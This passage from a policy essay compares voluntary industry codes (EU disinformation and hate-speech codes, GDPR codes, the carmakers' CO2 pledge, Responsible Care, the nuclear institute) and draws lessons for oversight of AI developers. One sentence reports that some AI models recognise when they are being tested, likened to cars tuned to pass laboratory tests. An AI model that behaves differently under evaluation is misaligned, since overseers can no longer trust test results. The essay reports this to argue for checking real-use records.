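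A removal can also be partial. X often blocked a post only in the country where someone had reported it, and Meta often made posts less visible instead of deleting them. Blocking a post in one country can be the right response if the post is illegal only there. But because of these differences, two platforms with the same score may have done very different things.

### Codes under data protection law

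The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, sets out a more detailed procedure for codes. An association of companies drafts a code and submits it to a national data protection authority for approval. If the code covers several countries, the authority must ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for an opinion before approving it.

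A code for private companies also needs a monitoring body, which the data protection authority accredits after checking its expertise and independence. This body decides whether a company qualifies, reviews it regularly and handles complaints. If a company breaks the code, the body must take appropriate action, such as suspending or excluding the company, and must inform the authority. If the body does its job badly, the authority can withdraw its accreditation and fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover, whichever is higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a role similar to the one data protection authorities already have in overseeing these monitoring bodies.

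A company can cite its adherence to a code of conduct as part of its evidence that it complies with the GDPR, but the data protection authority can still find an infringement. Authorities must also consider adherence when they set a fine. In some cases, a code can provide the legal basis for sending personal data outside the EU.

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct covers companies that store or process data for customers, and its members include Google, Microsoft and SAP. The Belgian data protection authority approved it in May 2021 and accredited a Brussels organisation, SCOPE Europe, to monitor it. A provider applies to have a particular service listed in a public register and explains how the service meets each of the code's requirements. SCOPE Europe examines the answers, asks for evidence and, if satisfied, lists the service. It repeats the review every year. The register also shows how much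 of the evidence came from independent audits, so customers can see whether they are relying mainly on the provider's own account.

There is no well-known case of SCOPE Europe suspending or excluding a major provider. This might mean that providers fix problems during the review, which would be a good result, or that SCOPE Europe avoids conflict with the companies it reviews because they fund it. The register doesn't show which explanation is right, because it lists only the services that passed. It would help to know how many applications SCOPE Europe rejected and how many services it required to make changes before they passed.

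Few industries have followed cloud providers in getting a GDPR code of conduct approved. By the end of 2024, more than six years after the GDPR took effect, authorities had approved only a handful of codes that each cover several countries, including two for cloud services and one for clinical research. The process is slow and expensive. Cloud companies had a version of their code in 2017 but didn't get approval until 2021. An industry also has to pay for a monitoring body, and in return its members get evidence of compliance that a regulator may still reject. Large cloud providers can justify the cost because their business customers ask for such evidence, but a group of small companies may well prefer to pay for legal advice instead.

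### How the three compare

| | Disinformation | Hate speech | Data protection (cloud code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Mostly what platforms report | Speed and removals in a sample of notices | Which services passed a review |
| Who checks | Auditors, and researchers where they have data | Auditors and organisations that send test notices | An accredited monitoring body |
| What a company loses by leaving | A benchmark for showing that it reduces risks | The same | Its place in the register and evidence for customers |
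| Can it drop single commitments? | Yes | Not in the same way | No, a service must meet all that apply |

The hate-speech code has the best measurements, and the data protection codes have the strongest monitor. The disinformation code has the broadest scope but was the easiest for signatories to leave gradually. X's departure drew press attention, while Microsoft dropped more than half of its commitments and remained a signatory.

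### What carries over to the AI code

The EU's AI code resembles the two platform codes as they now stand. Each code adds detail to a statute's broad duties, and a company that refuses to sign has to explain what it does instead. A regulator must consider a company's commitments when setting a fine, as under the GDPR.

But the AI code lacks two checks found in the older codes. It does not require an annual audit of whether signatories keep their commitments, and no accredited body can suspend a signatory that breaks them. Its outside evaluators test models, not compliance with the code, so the AI Office has to check compliance.

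The AI code is harder to leave gradually. A developer can reject a whole chapter, as xAI did with two of them, but it cannot sign the safety chapter and opt out of independent evaluation. An unhappy signatory therefore has to leave publicly or try to weaken the text at the next review. The experience of January 2025 suggests that companies will examine their commitments most closely just before enforcement begins. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and none of the leading developers left the AI code.

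Test notices could work for parts of the AI code. An organisation could send developers a hundred copyright complaints and time the replies, or set up websites that forbid crawling and record which developers' crawlers ignore the instruction. The hate-speech tests show that test dates should be secret, that reporters should mostly pose as ordinary users, and that results should be published separately for each company. They also suggest including some complaints that a developer should reject, so that a company that accepts every complaint does not get a perfect score.

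The method would not work for most of the safety chapter. Anyone with an account can report a post and see whether it disappears, but an outsider cannot see whether a developer assessed a model's risks honestly or encrypted its parameters. Platforms also handle millions of notices a year, so a sample of 3,000 can reveal a pattern, while a leading developer may release only a few major models in that time. Finally, a platform can still remove a post after a delay, but a developer cannot take back a model's parameters once someone has stolen them.

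## Industry codes for car emissions, chemical plants and nuclear power

Three older industrial codes have long records of results because outsiders can measure a car's exhaust, a factory's toxic releases and how often a reactor shuts down. It is harder for them to tell whether an AI developer assessed a risk honestly. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut emissions and missed their target. American chemical companies adopted a code after the Bhopal disaster, and researchers have found no sign that it reduced pollution. The owners of American nuclear plants set up their own inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident, and it has a much better reputation than the other two codes.

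### The carmakers' promise

In July 1998, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, committed on behalf of 11 companies, including BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars they sold in the EU. The target was 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers later promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

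The carmakers' commitment, published with the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), set a single numerical target with a deadline and used a standard laboratory test to measure emissions. But the target applied to the 11 companies' combined average, so no company had a target of its own. The official reports would also leave out individual companies' results, "to avoid competition being distorted".

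The carmakers expected the promise to replace any new emissions regulation. The European Parliament would have preferred binding limits, and the Commission said it would consider them if the carmakers broke the promise.

The table compares ACEA's results with steady progress from the 1995 level of about 185 grams. The results come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

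| Year | Actual average (g/km) | Steady progress towards 140 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 167.7 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 164.2 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 160.8 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 157.3 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 153.8 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 150.4 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 146.9 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 143.5 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140.0 |

The carmakers missed the target by 12.3 grams and achieved a little under three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean associations came within 3 grams of their targets a year later, helped by a recession that led people to buy smaller cars.

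The agreement had one checkpoint, an "estimated target range" of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The Commission had said it would consider legislation if ACEA missed this range. But carmakers could reach it by making less than half of the total cut in the first eight of the 13 years. They were within or below the range by 2002, according to Just Auto's *CO2 emissions from new cars falling in Europe*. When they passed the checkpoint, they were 5 grams above the level that steady cuts would have reached. Over the next three years, the average fell by only 2.8 grams.

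An anonymous EU source quoted in Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* expected a result of 145 to 148 grams, which proved too low. The source said it was common knowledge within the Commission that the target would probably be missed, but "politically incorrect" to mention it.

### Why the carmakers missed the target

One explanation is that customers wanted bigger cars. Average engine power rose from 77 kilowatts in 2002 to 84 in 2007, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010), and the average car gained 32 kilograms between 2004 and 2007. Better engines had to offset the extra power and weight before they could reduce emissions.

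Governments also did less to tax cars by their emissions than the Commission had hoped. But this is a weak excuse for the carmakers, because they had assumed in 1998 that they could reach 140 grams without new taxes.

The collective target probably made matters worse. A company that earned high profits on large cars kept those profits, while all 11 companies shared the blame for the missed target. Each company had the same reason as the two AI developers in the earlier example to leave the effort to others.

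The promise may have had some effect. The European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) concluded that better technology had delivered most of the reductions up to then. Buyers' switch to diesel, which emits less carbon dioxide per kilometre, explains at most about 3.5 of the 18.7 grams by which the average for all new cars fell between 2000 and 2008. But carmakers had commercial reasons to save fuel anyway, and because the Japanese and Korean associations had made the same promise, there was no large group of carmakers that had not made it to use as a comparison.

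The same 2007 review said that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and announced legislation. ACEA's average then fell by 7.4 grams in two years. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes that period's new fuel-saving models to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes. These three came at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the threat of a law.

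### What the binding law achieved

The EU adopted the law in 2009. It set an average of 130 grams for all new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a stricter target of 95 grams for 2020. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a charge if it missed that target. Since 2019 the charge has been €95 per gram for every car sold. ACEA's members sold about 11.5 million cars in 2008, so at that rate their shortfall would have cost them more than €13 billion.

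The law brought the official average below 130 grams by 2013, but the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that new cars' emissions on the road did not fall between 2009 and 2019. Manufacturers had concentrated on doing well in the laboratory test, which had many loopholes. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017. Emissions on the road began to fall in 2020, when stricter targets took effect, but mainly because people bought electric cars. Cars with combustion engines still emitted as much on the road as before.

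The law was also more lenient than it looked. For example, manufacturers could count a low-emission car more than once when calculating their average emissions. The Brussels Times' *Efforts to reduce CO2 emissions from passenger cars have almost failed* reports that the auditors found carmakers had avoided billions of euros in charges.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. At the end of the 1980s, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

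The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it required no particular result. For instance, a company had to show "ongoing reduction of wastes", which it could do by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the industry association that ran the programme described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association never expelled one for failing to comply.

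King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used a government register of toxic releases covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

Members were dirtier than other companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. A second analysis found that joining or leaving the programme had no significant effect, but few companies did either, so the test was weak. This second result is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but neither analysis showed any benefit.

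Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member's own reductions were no evidence that the programme worked.

### Correcting for who joined

Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If the companies with the hardest pollution problems join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and corrected for differences between companies that join the chemical industry's voluntary programme and those that don't. One of their methods relies on companies joining as a whole, while pollution differs from plant to plant. Suppose a company owns plants in New Jersey and Louisiana, and local pressure in New Jersey persuades it to join. That pressure should affect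 the Louisiana plant's pollution only through the programme. If Louisiana plants with such owners pollute more than similar plants nearby, the programme is a more likely cause than the type of company that joins.

Plants owned by members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the difference equalled nearly four years of reductions.

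The exact figure depends heavily on the data and the model. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was not statistically significant, with a range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method would also give misleading results if companies copied cleaner technology from one plant to another. Both versions found that the programme did not noticeably reduce pollution, but the evidence that it increased pollution is less certain.

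Membership could have increased pollution by relieving companies of outside pressure. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections from the US government, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. The EU's AI Office plans to send signatories fewer requests for information, and this finding is a reason for it to check the facts they volunteer.

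### Fewer accidents

The programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Even on the smaller estimate, the programme saved $180 million a year.

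Under the same code, which carried no penalties, the same companies apparently became safer but not cleaner. This is probably because they had their own reasons to follow good advice on preventing explosions, which kill their workers and destroy their plants, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

If this is right, AI developers will be more willing to keep some promises than others. A developer loses a lot if someone steals its model, so it will probably welcome shared advice on security. It loses less if its model gradually makes people more dependent on it or spreads a bias through thousands of companies' hiring decisions.

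### What outside certification added

In 2002, the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, announced that it would replace the old codes with a single management system and require outside certification. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the programme had pointed to these changes in reply to King and Lenox's findings. Certification began in 2005. Every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

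Certification was the obvious remedy, but two studies that compared members with other companies before and after 2005 found no measurable benefit:

| Study | Plants, 1996–2010 | Effect of certification |
|---|---|---|
| Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 | None detectable on emissions |
| Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* | 1,136 | None detectable on accidents |

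The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were low, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft, suggests another possible reason. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary scheme to improve.

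Audits under the White House accord could have the same problem because companies apparently set their own standards. An auditor can confirm that a developer follows its testing procedure without checking whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model.

### How the nuclear institute works

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve failed. A similar failure had occurred at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such lessons and inspect one another.

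All of the companies joined the institute. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers and managers from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each site. The team watches people work, interviews staff and examines maintenance records, and the institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

The industry's chief executives see the ratings, but the public does not. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute used the executives' annual meeting to show them which plants were doing well or badly. An executive whose plant had a poor rating sat among colleagues who knew that an accident there could close their own plants.

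Ratings also affect what the companies pay for insurance. The companies own a mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. It requires members to belong to the institute and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. Serious accidents are too rare for an insurer to set premiums from past claims alone, so it also relies on the inspectors' judgement.

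The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up the institute with its power to fine a company or shut its reactors. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Peach Bottom

The institute's pressure could take years to work. During the 1980s, its inspectors repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. The company promised improvements but changed little. In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

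The institute then became much tougher. In January 1988, its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing assessment that blamed senior management as well as the operators. The company's chairman and president both left within months, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

The case offers evidence both for and against the institute's effectiveness. Its inspectors correctly identified the problem before the regulator acted, and its criticism helped to remove the people responsible. But it had issued confidential warnings for years, without the knowledge of people living near the plant, and the executives left only after a shutdown had begun to cost the company a great deal of money.

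### Separating the institute from the regulator

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. Reactors' output rose from 56% of their maximum in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Rees considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

These figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the institute. The NRC also reacted to Three Mile Island by stationing inspectors at every plant and ordering changes to equipment, control rooms and emergency plans. Companies also earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. Since every company joined at about the same time, there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study the chemical industry partly because it did have non-members for comparison.

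The best evidence that the institute had an effect separate from the regulator's comes from the subjects the regulator left to it. In 1985, the NRC decided to rely on the institute's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing detailed rules. A court later held that Congress had required binding rules, which the NRC issued in 1993, but accreditation remained the usual way to meet them. The institute also rated the quality of management, which is hard to write into a rule. It is reasonable to credit the institute with some of the improvement in these areas, though nobody has measured how much.

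The institute and the NRC both inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio during an acid leak that lasted for years, but neither stopped it. In 2002, workers discovered that the acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick.

### Targets and inspectors for AI

Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes can draw on outside pressure to discipline members, check compliance impartially, and give members a forum in which to revise the rules. The carmakers had a numerical target, but no company was individually responsible for meeting it. The chemical companies at first had neither a numerical target nor inspectors. The nuclear companies had inspectors who knew the work and a regulator that could act on their findings.

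AI has no equivalent of grams per kilometre, because developers choose their own tests and thresholds. The amount of computing used in training is easy to state, but it measures a model's size rather than how dangerous it is. A few narrower targets would be possible now, such as the number of days a developer takes to report a serious incident, or the share of its test environments that an inspector finds wrongly connected to the internet.

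The carmakers' experience also suggests that a numerical target can fail if companies can meet it in tests without meeting it in normal use. Engineers designed cars to do well in the laboratory, and some AI models already recognise when they are being tested. The EU now collects fuel consumption data from meters inside new cars, which shows how far the laboratory figures differ from real driving. The equivalent for AI would be records of what models do in normal use, checked by someone other than the developer.

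AI companies would find the nuclear industry's peer inspections harder to copy. In 1979, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they could let another company's engineers inspect their plants without losing customers. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see research that is very valuable to a competitor. Outside evaluators such as METR avoid this problem, but they have never run a leading AI company's systems. Former employees of several developers, bound by strict confidentiality, might come closest to the nuclear industry's inspection teams.

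Confidential ratings are easier to imagine. There are few enough leading AI developers that their chief executives could meet in one room, where an evaluator could show them how each company compares on security, testing and incident reporting. But Peach Bottom suggests that embarrassment alone changes behavior slowly, even among executives who were not competing for the same customers.

### Who could punish a poor performer

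An industry association is badly placed to punish its own members. King and Lenox point out that competition law often prevents companies from agreeing to penalise one another, and that an association's judgements may serve some members' interests. They suggest that "informed outsiders" should impose the sanctions.

Europe's AI Office has the legal powers to fill the NRC's role, but no American agency has comparable powers over AI models. In the United States, an institute like the nuclear industry's could identify a careless developer, but it would have no regulator to turn to if the developer ignored it. California's law does impose penalties, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a closed reactor.

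Insurance could put some of the missing pressure on developers. If the law required them to insure against damage to others, an insurer could charge more to a company with poor security or refuse to cover it. Insurers would need an inspectorate they trusted, because there have been too few serious AI accidents to calculate a fair premium.

### Shared fate

The nuclear companies were willing to inspect one another because each had reason to fear that a serious accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them. The title of Rees's book refers to this shared risk. Chemical companies had a milder version of the same problem after Bhopal. Surveys found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

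Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when a whole industry bears the cost of failure, each company is tempted to leave the work of preventing it to others. This temptation grows with the number of companies. Suppose a €10 million precaution at one company would save its industry an average of €50 million in lost sales, spread equally among the companies. With four companies, each saves €12.5 million, so even the company that pays for the precaution gains. With 180 companies, roughly the chemical association's membership, each saves less than €280,000.

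By this measure, AI is closer to nuclear power than to chemicals, because a few companies develop the most advanced models. But the calculation assumes that an accident at one company also reduces its rivals' sales. Households in 1979 could not switch electricity companies after an accident, but a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Google the same week, so a moderately serious accident could help a developer's competitors.

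A catastrophe would be different, because governments might restrict every developer. The break-ins of 2026 already had some of this effect. The six companies that signed the White House accord afterwards evidently saw a shared political risk, though they still compete for customers.

Companies can also protect a shared reputation without reducing the danger. King and Lenox make this point about the chemical industry, whose association wanted to restore public confidence and could do so partly through publicity. AI developers could likewise spend money persuading governments that another accident is unlikely.

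Governments can strengthen shared fate by law. If a nuclear accident in the United States causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every company with a reactor must help pay the rest, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives each company a financial interest in how carefully the others behave. A similar fund for AI would give Google a reason to care about security at Meta, and both a reason to accept a common inspectorate. Dividing the bill would be harder than for reactors, which are easy to count. Legislators would have to base each company's share on revenue, computing power or some measure of risk. Risk would be the fairest basis, but nobody yet knows how to calculate it.
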